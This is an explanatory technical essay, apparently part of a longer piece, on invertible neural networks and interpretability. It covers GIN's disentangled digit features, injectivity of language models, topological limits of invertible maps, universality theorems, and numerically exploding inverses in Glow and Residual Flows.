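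A control model, which is an untrained copy of the network, provides a baseline. One can train the same kind of map on both networks and compare the results. For the largest Pythia model and the eight-layer map, there was almost no difference, so the perfect match can't be attributed to training. The linear map does show a difference. Earlier researchers also used control tasks, which measure how well a map can learn arbitrary associations that we wouldn't expect the network to represent.

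The objection applies less directly to T, the translator of Esser and colleagues. Sutter and colleagues train φ to make the network give the answers on which they then score it. Esser and colleagues train T only on hidden features and pairs of images, without the classifier's outputs. The classifier's response to an edit is therefore independent evidence that the edited property affects its answer.

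However, this doesn't show that the layer represents the property in a simple form. A powerful enough T attached directly to the pixels could learn to recognise the digit on its own. Editing T's digit factor would then change the digit in the image, and so the classifier's answer, even though the classifier has computed nothing at that point.

The SqueezeNet experiment covers the whole of training, so the network at the start serves as something close to a control model. At that point, the features explained mainly the background colour. But the results for Pythia show that untrained networks can preserve much more information than a simple method can extract. The 2.57% for digits after 4,000 steps may therefore partly reflect the limits of the INN, and some of the later increase may have occurred because the digit became easier to extract.

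## Does invertibility make the learned features meaningful?

An exact inverse guarantees that the features of an INN together determine the input, but it doesn't constrain what any single feature represents. People can interpret a feature that follows one recognisable property, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, but an invertible map can just as well produce features that each mix slant, thickness and height.

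The peer reviewers of i-RevNet raised a related doubt. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, they rated the paper highly, but there were comments asking why invertibility should be surprising in a network that classifies well. One can take any ordinary network φ and output the image next to φ's features:

F(x) = (x, φ(x)).

F outputs the image x together with φ(x), so it loses no information. It also classifies as well as φ, because a linear readout can ignore the copy of x and use only φ(x). But inverting F only reads off that copy, which doesn't show how φ computes its output.

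F is injective but not bijective, since it has more outputs than inputs. A bijective network has no room for a full copy, but a single coupling block can do almost the same thing. Let x₂ be one corner pixel with a value between 0 and 1, x₁ the rest of the photograph, and φ(x₁) an ordinary network's logit for "flamingo" against "heron". The block

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ + 1000 φ(x₁)

is bijective, and the readout z₂/1000 never differs from φ(x₁) by more than 0.001. Suppose the logit is −2 and we want a counterfactual with a logit of 1. The step raises z₂ by 3,000, and the inverse returns the same photograph with a corner pixel about 3,000 times brighter than white. The classifier really does give this image a logit of 1, but the image says nothing about what makes a bird look like a flamingo to φ.

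### How i-RevNet arranges its features

Jacobsen and colleagues tested how well the features in each block of their bijective i-RevNet separate image classes. They trained two simple classifiers on the features of every block, using about 120,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. A linear support vector machine separates classes with flat surfaces. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the training image with the most similar features, so it works well only if images of the same class lie close together.

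Both classifiers became more accurate with depth, most steeply over the last three layers. The features of an ordinary ResNet followed the same pattern. Jacobsen and colleagues call this progressive separation and contraction, and propose it as an alternative explanation for the success of deep networks. On this view, the layers gradually move images of the same class closer together and images of different classes further apart, and the readout can then discard the remaining detail in one step.

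The information about the class was also concentrated in a small part of the feature space. After averaging over image positions, the last layer has 3,072 features. Jacobsen and colleagues kept only the directions in which these features vary most, and accuracy fell significantly only when they kept 200 directions or fewer.

These measurements don't fully answer the copying objection, because F could pass the same tests. The layers of φ separate the classes on their own, and averaging over positions would reduce the copied photograph to its three mean colours. Another experiment gives better evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues computed points on the straight line between the features of two images and inverted each point. In the network with the corner pixel, this would produce a cross-fade of the two photographs. i-RevNet instead produced noisy but mostly recognisable images, and in some sequences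 an object appeared to rotate. So i-RevNet transforms the image rather than simply copying it to the last layer.

But these experiments don't test individual features. If we rotate the feature space so that every new feature is a mixture of the old ones, the points between two images stay the same, distances don't change, and flat surfaces remain flat. The experiments would therefore give practically the same results whether each feature follows one property or mixes them all.

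### Why likelihood does not fix the features

It might seem that training a network to model the images themselves, and not just their labels, would remove this freedom. Suppose that images of a digit vary only in slant a and thickness b, and that these are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. A normalizing flow that outputs a and b is then a perfect model. A second flow could output

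u = (a − b)/√2, v = (a + b)/√2,

which are the same features rotated by 45 degrees. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the sum of their squares, and u² + v² = a² + b². So u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. Rotation doesn't change volume either, so the two flows give every image exactly the same density, and no amount of data can favour one over the other. But they describe the images differently. Raising u by 1 while keeping v fixed increases the slant by 0.71 and reduces the thickness by 0.71.

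This also happens in practice. In *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020) describe an invertible network for handwritten digits, by Ardizzone and others (2019), whose feature space contained meaningful directions that were not aligned with the individual features. That network received the digit's label as an extra input, and its features followed the same distribution whatever the label, so rotating them would not have changed the training objective.

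Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent features behind observed data. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, ICA can find them as long as they are not Gaussian. For example, two independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the new coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other can have only one value. The original axes are the only ones that give independent features, apart from changes of order, sign and scale.

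An INN can get around this because it isn't limited to linear maps. It can stretch each uniform feature into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squeeze them back into uniform features. This turns (0.98, 0.50) into (0.93, 0.93), for example. The new features are still independent and uniform, but each mixes both of the old ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the guarantee for linear mixtures does not extend to general nonlinear ones.

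Independent features need not be meaningful. Consider a flow that processes an image one pixel at a time. The first feature can record where the first pixel's value falls within its usual range, the second where the second pixel's value falls within its usual range given the first, and so on. If the flow is flexible enough, these features are independent for any collection of images. Starting from the last pixel gives a different set of independent features, and there is no reason to expect a feature in either set to correspond to slant.

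### How class labels can help

Khemakhem and others proved in 2019 that the features can be recovered if each input comes with extra information, such as a class label or a time. Sorrenson and colleagues adapted this result to INNs.

To see why labels help, suppose that slant and thickness are independent within each class, but that their variances are 1 and 4 for class A and 4 and 1 for class B. Halving the thickness gives class A equal variances, and rotating its features then leaves them independent. But halving the thickness gives class B variances of 4 and 0.25, so after a 45-degree rotation its features have a correlation of 0.88 in absolute value. A model that requires independence within every class therefore can't use this rotation.

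The generative classifiers of Ardizzone, Mackowiak and their colleagues give every class the same variance in every direction, so the classes differ only in their centres. Rotating the features and the class centres together doesn't change the score of any class, so training doesn't determine the individual features.

Sorrenson and colleagues assume that an invertible map produced the data from n informative features and some noise. Within each class, the informative features are independent and Gaussian, with means and variances that depend on the class, while the noise has the same distribution in every class. There must be at least 2n + 1 classes whose means and variances vary enough, and the learned model must match the true density of every class exactly. Under these conditions, each true feature zᵢ corresponds to exactly one learned feature wⱼ:

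zᵢ = aᵢwⱼ + bᵢ,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are constants. The learned features that correspond to no true one contain only noise, so nobody has to know n in advance.

The proof compares the log density of an input under two classes. The determinant and the noise don't depend on the class, so they cancel. For Gaussians, the remaining difference contains only multiples of the features and their squares, plus a constant. With enough classes, one can solve the resulting equations to write every true feature zᵢ and its square zᵢ² as weighted sums of the learned features wⱼ and their squares. If z₁ = w₁ + w₂, then z₁² contains the product 2w₁w₂, which no such sum can produce. If z₁ contained w₁², its square would contain w₁⁴, which is also impossible. So each true feature can depend on only one learned feature, and only linearly.

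"Noise" here can include variation that is easy to see. If people wrote all ten digits with the same range of slants, slant would count as noise, and the theorem would not guarantee it a feature of its own.

*Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) summarises the finding as showing that a solution is identifiable only with additional information, such as labels. That is too strong as a general rule, since restricting the map can also work, as linear ICA shows. Not every restriction helps, though, because requiring the map to preserve volume would still allow rotations. Esser and colleagues used another kind of additional information, pairs of images that share a concept, but rotating the numbers within a single factor doesn't change their loss.

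### A test with known features

Sorrenson and colleagues built the General Incompressible-flow Network (GIN) to apply this theory. It consists of affine coupling blocks, modified so that the last log-scale in each block is minus the sum of the others. If the others are 0.7 and −0.2, the last is −0.5. The log-scales then add up to zero, so the determinant is always 1. Unlike a network made of additive blocks, GIN can still stretch some numbers, but only by shrinking others.

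Sorrenson and colleagues constrained GIN to preserve volume so that they could rank its features by importance. An unrestricted flow can rescale its features freely, so a large spread doesn't show that a feature matters. They wanted GIN's features to behave like those of principal component analysis, a linear method that only rotates the data, where the features with the largest standard deviations account for most of the variation. The analogy is imperfect because a rotation preserves all lengths and GIN preserves only volume. Doubling one feature and halving another leaves the volume and the likelihood unchanged but can reverse their ranking.

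The first test used points from five classes, with two informative features and eight added dimensions of weak noise. A randomly initialised coupling network scrambled all ten numbers. Given only the scrambled points and their labels, GIN recovered the two informative features and gave the other eight dimensions much smaller standard deviations.

GIN worked only if the classes overlapped enough. When they were too far apart, it tended to split a feature shared by different classes into two or more. More data solved this when the gaps were moderate. Too low a learning rate also led to split features.

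With only three classes, GIN did about as well, although the theorem requires five classes for two features. Sorrenson and colleagues conclude that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, the test was favourable to GIN because the network that scrambled the data also consisted of eight coupling blocks.

### Features of handwritten digits

Sorrenson and colleagues then trained GIN on 240,000 labelled digits from EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters. They varied one feature at a time from −2 to +2 standard deviations, kept the others at their means and ran the network in reverse to produce images. Of the 784 features, only the 22 with the largest standard deviations visibly changed the digits. The first eight affected all digits about equally, while the other 14 changed particular strokes.

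| Rank | What the feature changes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Width of the upper half | All digits |
| 3 | Height | All digits |
| 4 | How bent the digit is | All digits |
| 8 | Width of the lower half | All digits |
| 11 | Curved lines at the middle right | Digits with such lines |
| 13 | Top left stroke | 2, 3 and 7 |
| 16 | Lower right stroke | 2 |

Slant and line thickness also had their own features. Earlier methods had usually found a single feature for width, but the two found here make sense because a person can widen one half of a digit without widening the other. The separation wasn't complete, since both width features also changed the slant somewhat.

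The theorem does not guarantee these results. Ten classes are enough for at most four informative features, and 22 features would require 45 classes. The assumption that features are independent within a class is also doubtful. Sorrenson and colleagues argue that the decision to write a 3 plausibly causes the hand movements that produce it, so the movements could be independent once the digit is known. But if people who slant their digits also tend to write narrow ones, slant and width are correlated even within a class.

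The Gaussian assumption also makes GIN's samples less faithful to the data. About 5% of the sevens in the dataset have a crossbar, but Sorrenson and colleagues saw none among the sevens GIN generated. A crossbar is either present or absent, so a single Gaussian for all sevens describes it poorly. They suggest treating sevens with and without crossbars as separate classes, which would also bring the number of classes closer to what the theorem requires.

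They named the features by looking at the pictures. Nobody knows the true features of handwriting, so the learned features can't be compared with them, as they could in the test with artificial data. One could instead train several networks from different random starting points. If training determines the features, each network should learn the same 22, apart from order and scale.

GIN is the best example here of an INN learning meaningful features, and invertibility contributed to this. It provides an exact likelihood to train on, and it lets a person change a feature and inspect the digit that the inverse produces. But slant and height got features of their own because of the labels and the assumed distribution within each class. Sorrenson and colleagues also left open whether the method would work on larger problems.

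### Language models that preserve their input

Preserving information is not enough to make a model understandable, since ordinary language models already preserve their input and are still hard to understand. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token, where the state is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights.

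The theorem covers standard transformers that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. It is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (x − 3)² is zero only at x = 3, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly 3. So it's enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. There are only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

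Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has probability zero of moving the weights to a point where two prompts collide. They prove that a step of gradient descent can't compress a region of positive volume into a set with no volume, except from starting points that have probability zero. Sutter and colleagues had already proved a similar result for untrained transformers, but it concerned the states at all positions together.

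The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, far above their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions, although the tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

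Reducing the weights to four-bit precision caused no collisions either, but rounding the states can. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which builds on an earlier version of this work, reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with states rounded to eight bits, but a modest number at four bits, mostly in deeper layers. As prompts became longer, the pairs that were hardest to tell apart also became less separated relative to how much the prompts differed.

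Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from the states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so their algorithm, SipIt, tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and moves to the second position. Gradients guide the search so that it tries fewer tokens. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

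This clearly matters for privacy, because anyone who obtains these states can recover the user's text. It matters less for interpretability, because SipIt runs the model forwards on one guess after another, which requires no understanding of the model's computation. It returns the prompt, which a researcher studying the model usually already has.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the theorem gives interpretability research a sound basis. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's states. If a probe fails, the theorem implies that the states still contain the information. But researchers usually want to know whether the model represents the property in a form that its later layers can use, and a unique state for every prompt doesn't settle that. Suppose we assigned a random real number to every possible prompt. With probability one, no two prompts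 would share a number, so each number would identify its prompt. But without the list of assignments, no one could learn anything about a prompt's grammar or subject from its number.

The theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random and the model can't do anything useful. Injectivity therefore doesn't distinguish a model with meaningful features from one without them.

Unlike these language models, a bijective INN can map every feature vector back to an input. Sorrenson and colleagues could therefore vary a single feature in GIN and look at the resulting digit. Prompts are discrete, so almost all vectors near a prompt's state in a language model belong to no prompt, and if someone changes one number in the state, there is usually no text to recover.

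## Which functions are out of reach, and when does the inverse fail?

Some tasks that are easy for an ordinary network are impossible for an invertible one. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and should answer "inside" if it is between −1 and 1 and "outside" otherwise. A continuous invertible map on a line always rises or always falls, because otherwise it would take some value twice. With a linear readout, the same is true of the logit, so it changes sign at most once. The classifier can separate small numbers from large ones, but it can't give −2 and 2 the same answer and 0 a different one. For inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, its best cut is at −1 or 1, which classifies three quarters of them correctly.

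*On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives an even smaller example, with only the inputs −1, 0 and ½. A continuous-time flow cannot put 0 on one side of a threshold and both −1 and ½ on the other, because the paths of two points would have to cross, which never happens in such a flow.

The standard example in the plane is a disc of one class inside a ring of another. A continuous invertible map can bend and stretch the ring but can't cut it open, so any circle in the ring that surrounds the disc becomes a closed loop around the disc's image. If the whole loop lies on one side of a straight line, so does everything inside it, including the image of the disc. A linear readout therefore has to misclassify some point of the ring or the disc. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) proves this for any number of input dimensions. The paper is about neural ordinary differential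 equations (neural ODEs), which are networks built as continuous-time flows, but the loop argument needs only a continuous invertible map, so it also covers coupling networks and i-ResNets.

The limit need not lower measured accuracy much. A network can cut a narrow gap in the ring, pull the disc out through it and misclassify only the points in the gap. A gap of 0.01 radians contains 0.16% of the ring. In high dimensions, the gap can be too small for any test to find. The bijective network of Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had perfect test accuracy, but by the same argument it must have misclassified some points on one of its two concentric spheres, no matter how it was trained.

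### An extra coordinate and its price

The task on the line becomes easy if we add a second coordinate p, set it to zero for every input, and apply the coupling block

(x, p) → (x, p + x²).

The features are then (x, x²), and the logit z₂ − 1 is negative inside the interval and positive outside it. An extra dimension also makes it possible to separate the disc from the ring. In an experiment in *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs* (2020), a flow used a third dimension to separate the enclosed class from the class around it.

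But the counterfactuals stop working. The input x = 0.5 has the features (0.5, 0.25) and the logit −0.75. To reach the boundary, we raise z₂ to 1 and run the block backwards, which gives x = 0.5 and p = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Every real input has p = 0, so this is not a valid input. If we drop p, we get the original x = 0.5 back, which is still classified as "inside".

The features of valid inputs lie only on the parabola z₂ = z₁². The boundary z₂ = 1 meets it at two points, corresponding to x = −1 and x = 1, and finding them requires solving an equation or searching, as with an ordinary network. Isofactuals have the same problem. The features (0.3, 0.25) give the same logit as x = 0.5 but invert to p = 0.16 instead of 0. In the injective i-RevNet, padding doubles the number of features, so at any image only half of the independent directions of change stay within the features of possible inputs,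 even for tiny steps. Extra width therefore lets the network compute more functions but weakens the guarantee behind its counterfactuals.

Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, add that a flow padded with zeros usually also loses its exact density. They mention that Lee and others instead fill the extra coordinates with random noise. Every value of p is then possible, including 0.75. But if p has a standard deviation of 1, the noise alone makes the classifier above output "outside" for x = 0.5 in 23% of cases. Training would probably correct this by scaling down the noise, for example by using 0.01p + x² as the second feature. The counterfactual for x = 0.5 then needs p = 75, which is 75 standard deviations from the mean and would never occur in practice.

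Another way around this limit is to give each point a velocity as well as a position. *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs* reports that points can then pass through each other. But the velocities are also extra coordinates, so someone who knows only the final positions can't run the network backwards.

More padding can even reduce accuracy. Shekhar and colleagues varied the number of latent variables in networks for inverse problems and padded the input to match. Adding dimensions first improved the results and then made them worse, and over a wider range the curve had several dips.

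### Padding that returns to zero

Neural ODEs and i-ResNets can't represent every invertible function. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, prove that neither can turn x into −x on a line, at any depth. In a neural ODE, the path from 1 to −1 would have to cross the path from 0 to 0, and paths can't cross. In an i-ResNet, each layer changes the difference between two numbers by less than the difference itself, so the larger number stays larger. The proof extends to higher dimensions, where neither model can keep every point of a dividing surface fixed while moving a point from one side to the other, as a reflection does.

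Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a five-layer i-ResNet to compute −x for numbers between −10 and 10. Its mean squared error was 33.39, about the same as answering 0 every time. With one extra coordinate, the error fell below 10⁻¹⁰. This limit hardly matters for a classifier, because the readout can reverse the sign of a weight. It matters more when the invertible network's output is itself the answer, as in inverse problems.

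Zhang and colleagues prove that doubling the number of coordinates is enough for a flow to represent any continuous invertible function. Their flow takes (x, 0) to (h(x), 0), where h is the desired function, and uses the extra coordinates to keep points from colliding. When h(x) = −x, the points 1 and −1 both have a first coordinate of 0 halfway through, but their second coordinates are −4 and 4.

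This kind of padding keeps counterfactuals valid because the extra coordinates end at zero. If one changes h(x) to another possible output and leaves the zeros alone, the inverse returns a valid input. But the remaining coordinates are still a continuous invertible function of the input, so a linear readout can't separate the disc from the ring. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) proves a related limit for flows whose added coordinates must return to zero. For example, such a flow can't map (x, 0) to (x², 0), because that would send −1 and 1 to the same point. Padding can therefore let a network with a linear readout have valid counterfactuals everywhere or escape the topological limit, but not both.

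Zhang and colleagues prove that neural ODEs can approximate practically any function on a bounded region, invertible or not, if the extra coordinates may keep their values and a linear layer follows. The same holds for i-ResNets if the function also has a finite Lipschitz constant. A function with r outputs needs r extra coordinates. The proof uses the copying construction from the previous section, so it shows that an accurate network exists but not that the network's inverse explains anything.

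Zhang and colleagues also tested padding on CIFAR-10 images, adding up to seven channels of zeros to the three colour channels. In large enough networks, the test loss fell more slowly after the third extra channel, when the number of coordinates has doubled. They treat this as support for the doubling theorem. But by their other theorem, a ten-class classifier with a linear readout needs only ten extra coordinates. A single channel adds 1,024, so the slowdown probably has another cause.

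### Universality theorems

A family of networks is universal for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every tolerance, some network in the family approximates the function to within that tolerance. *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) proves that affine coupling blocks with invertible matrices between them are universal for invertible functions of two or more numbers, provided the function and its inverse are both twice continuously differentiable. The functions s and t inside the blocks must come from a family, such as ReLU networks, that can itself approximate any smooth function. Blocks that change only one number at a time are enough.

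Coupling networks can approximate every smooth invertible map, but they still can't put the disc and the ring from the earlier example on different sides of a line, because no continuous invertible map of the plane can.

The theorem limits the average error over a bounded region, not the error at each point. An error of 10 on a thousandth of the region adds only 0.01 to the average, so the network can still be badly wrong about a few inputs. For two more flexible designs, deep sigmoidal flows and sum-of-squares polynomial flows, Teshima and colleagues prove a limit on the error at every point. They caution that their result may not apply directly to image models such as Glow, which use convolutions inside the blocks. *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to neural ODEs.

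An approximation can be close to a function at every point and still have inaccurate slopes. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Gradient-based explanations and the density of a normalizing flow both depend on slopes. *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) proves a stronger kind of universality, covering derivatives as well as values, for coupling networks that take extra parameters as input.

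A normalizing flow doesn't have to match a particular function, as long as it turns the data into the chosen simple distribution. Draxler and colleagues prove that affine coupling blocks can do this by adding one block after another. Each block rotates the data, then shifts and rescales half of the coordinates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 given the other half. If a coordinate had mean m and standard deviation σ before this step, the step lowers the loss by

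½(m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

averaged over the values of the other half. For m = 2 and σ = 3, this is about 4.9. The process stops only when there is nothing left to correct under any rotation, and the standard normal distribution is the only one with this property.

The theorem assumes that the data have a continuous density that is positive everywhere, with finite mean and variance. Convergence here means that the amount by which one more block could improve the loss goes to zero. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that the loss also reaches its minimum, as it did in a two-dimensional test.

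Flows that preserve volume are not universal. In one dimension, such a flow can only shift or reflect the data, or also rescale it if the flow may multiply all volumes by one constant. It can therefore produce a normal distribution only from data that is already normally distributed. In more dimensions, it can bend the data, but the density of an input is still a constant times the density of its features. Draxler and colleagues prove that the modelled density therefore has as many peaks as the density of the features. GIN preserves volume and uses one Gaussian per class, so its density for sevens has a single peak. This is another reason why the sevens it generated had no crossbars. Draxler and colleagues suggest replacing the Gaussian with a learned distribution that can have several peaks.

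These limits remain despite new guarantees for training on finite data. Shekhar and colleagues bound the error of trained invertible networks, including i-ResNets, without earlier work's assumption that the data stay within a bounded region. However, they assume, among other things, that some network in the family can fit the data, which is false in the cases the topological limits describe.

### Why a universal network may need great depth

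None of these universality theorems for coupling networks limits the number of blocks in advance. According to Draxler and colleagues, Koehler and others proved in 2021 that three affine coupling blocks can approximate any distribution. But as the allowed error shrinks, the scale factors in these blocks approach zero and their shifts approach step functions, so the inverse stretches distances without limit. Draxler and colleagues instead fix a maximum by which each block may stretch or shrink distances. This keeps the blocks numerically stable, but a lower maximum requires more blocks.

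An i-ResNet needs many layers to stretch distances by a large factor, because each layer stretches them by a factor of less than 2. A function that stretches distances by 1,000 needs at least ten layers, since nine would stretch them by less than 2⁹ = 512. The general construction of Zhang and colleagues, which pads the input, uses about 1,004 layers.

When the data fall into separate groups, the inverse has to stretch part of the feature space by a large factor. Suppose half of the inputs lie between −2 and −1 and half between 1 and 2, and a flow turns them into a standard normal feature. If the flow assigns the gap a probability of 0.001, the gap has to fit into a range of features only 0.0025 wide. The gap is 2 wide, so the inverse stretches that range by a factor of about 800. If the Lipschitz constant of g is 0.5, each inverse layer of an i-ResNet stretches by at most 2, so the network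 needs at least ten layers. A probability of one in a million takes at least 20 layers, and no finite depth can give the gap zero probability.

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between stability and expressive power, which Cornish and others studied. One proposed way to avoid this trade-off is to use a mixture of several networks with limited Lipschitz constants. In the example, each group of inputs could have its own network, but an input would no longer have a single feature vector to edit.

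The gap also affects explanations. A classifier that distinguishes the two groups should put its boundary in the gap, so the inverse computes counterfactuals at the boundary from the feature values where it is most sensitive. In the example, changing the feature by 0.001 moves the input by about 0.8.

### When rounding destroys the inverse

A computer stores numbers with limited precision. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Consider an affine coupling block that scales a number by e⁻²⁰, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and adds 1:

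z = x · e⁻²⁰ + 1.

If a block computes z = e⁻²⁰x + 1, its exact inverse is x = (z − 1) · e²⁰. But in 32-bit arithmetic, z rounds to exactly 1 for x = 1, x = 2 or x = −3, so the computed inverse is 0 every time. An input of 30 is just large enough for z to round up to the next available number, and the inverse returns 58. With 64-bit numbers, the same block recovers x to about seven decimal places, but the three smaller inputs are again returned as 0 if the factor is e⁻⁴⁰.

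The scale factors in single blocks don't have to be so extreme. In one of Behrmann and colleagues' examples, each block multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Undoing a block multiplies any earlier error by 10, so after eight blocks an error in the eighth decimal place has become as large as the input. If δ is the rounding error on the way forwards and δ′ the one on the way back, the error in the recovered input is at most

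Lip(T⁻¹) · δ + δ′,

where Lip(T⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues speak of an exploding inverse when the factor by which the inverse stretches distances can become arbitrarily large.

Additive and affine coupling blocks provably differ in how much they can stretch distances. An additive block with shift function m and its inverse both stretch distances by at most 1 + Lip(m), whatever the input. An affine block has such a limit only within a bounded range of inputs, because it multiplies x₂ by a scale that depends on x₁. A small change in x₁ therefore has an effect proportional to x₂, which can be arbitrarily large.

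Additive blocks can still fail in a long stack. If Lip(m) is 1, the Lipschitz bound is 2 for each block and 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, for a stack of 48. Trained networks usually stay far below such bounds, which Behrmann and colleagues use to compare designs, not to predict errors.

### Failures in trained networks

Behrmann and colleagues ran two published flows trained on CIFAR-10 forwards and backwards on images. The flows were Glow with affine blocks and a Residual Flow, which is an improved i-ResNet. The table gives the share of images for which Glow's reconstruction error was infinite, and the average error for the rest.

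| Images | Glow: infinite error | Glow: other images | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | – | 0.002 to 0.017 |

Glow's inverse was extremely accurate on images like its training data but failed completely on many others. The Residual Flow's inverse never failed, but its error on familiar images was several hundred times larger than Glow's, probably because it is computed by a limited number of repeated substitutions.

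When the inverse fails for an image, the density the flow computes for it is also unreliable, because the density formula assumes an invertible map. This affects tests that use density to detect unfamiliar images. But a failed inverse doesn't explain why Glow gives images of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images, since Glow reconstructed the house numbers almost perfectly.

The inverse can also fail on training data. Training a flow on images usually involves adding random noise, smaller than one colour level, to fill the gaps between the discrete colour values. For models of faces, Behrmann and colleagues searched within this noise for the version of a training photograph with the largest reconstruction error. The versions they found looked identical to the original, but the affine models' reconstructions of them failed completely. The Residual Flow stayed stable. Some faces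 that an affine model generated from random features also contained invalid pixels.

A flow's training loss at least discourages such failures near the training data, because its determinant term penalizes shrinking distances almost to zero in any direction. A classification loss has no such term, and shrinking differences that don't affect the label may even help a classifier. The next table shows CIFAR-10 classifiers that Behrmann and colleagues trained with and without an extra loss term. All six classified between 89% and 90% of the test images correctly.

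| Blocks | Extra term | Largest stretch by the inverse | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 16 | 0.043 |
| Additive | Stretch penalty | 11 | 0.0011 |
| Additive | Flow loss | 26 | 0.0010 |
| Affine | None | 5 × 10¹¹ | Infinite |
| Affine | Stretch penalty | 10 | 0.0010 |
| Affine | Flow loss | 29 | 0.0013 |

The inverse's stretch factors are the reciprocals of the smallest factors the researchers measured in the forward pass. A stretch of 5 × 10¹¹ turns a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ into an error of 50,000. The plain additive classifier had a fairly large error even though its inverse stretched little. Its forward pass stretched distances by up to 4,400, and rounding errors are larger for larger numbers. One of the six networks had lost its inverse, which could not be detected from accuracy.

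Later large transformer-based flows, such as TarFlow, also combine an exponential scale with a shift, so their formula doesn't limit the stretch either. Behrmann and colleagues didn't study autoregressive networks like these, so their measurements don't show how often the inverse fails in current ones.

### Remedies

The flow loss in the table is the loss of a normalizing flow with a very small weight. It costs almost nothing to compute, because coupling blocks supply the determinant anyway. The stretch penalty compares the features of an image x with those of a slightly shifted copy,

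‖T(x) − T(x + εv)‖ / ε,

where v is a random direction of length 1 and ε is 0.1, and does the same for the inverse. Training then keeps both from becoming too large. Too high a weight on either term lowers accuracy, and both work only near the training images. That may be enough for saving memory during training, where the inverse only has to recover the training data. Counterfactuals need more, because edited features can lie far from those of any training image.

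Changing the architecture gives wider protection. Keeping the scale factors of affine blocks between 0.5 and 1 prevented visible failures on generated CIFAR-10 images, but not in the search for badly reconstructed faces. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the shift functions in additive blocks guarantees stability for all inputs, as the limit on g does in an i-ResNet. Behrmann and colleagues recommend Residual Flows when the inverse has to work everywhere.

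Such a guarantee also limits what the network can learn. Suppose a measurement shrinks some detail x to 0.01x, and a network is trained to imitate the measurement and then inverted to recover x. The exact inverse would multiply the measurement by 100, including its noise. A single residual layer with a Lipschitz limit of 0.9 can't shrink anything below 0.1x, so its inverse multiplies by at most 10. It amplifies the noise less but recovers the detail at only a tenth of its original size. For i-ResNets trained to imitate a measurement, *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* reports that this smoothing depends at most on the mean and variance of the training data, so it can't draw on finer knowledge of what real images look like. The proposed remedy is again an extra term in the training loss.

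Storing numbers with a fixed number of decimal places eliminates rounding errors in additive blocks. If x₂ is 0.137 and the computer rounds m(x₁) to 1.235, the sum is exactly 1.372, and subtracting 1.235 gives exactly 0.137. Behrmann and colleagues note that this works however unstable the network is, because the same shift is added and then subtracted. With this method, the network reconstructs an unedited input exactly, but an unstable inverse still turns a tiny edit to the features into a huge change in the image.

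### What a failed inverse does to an explanation

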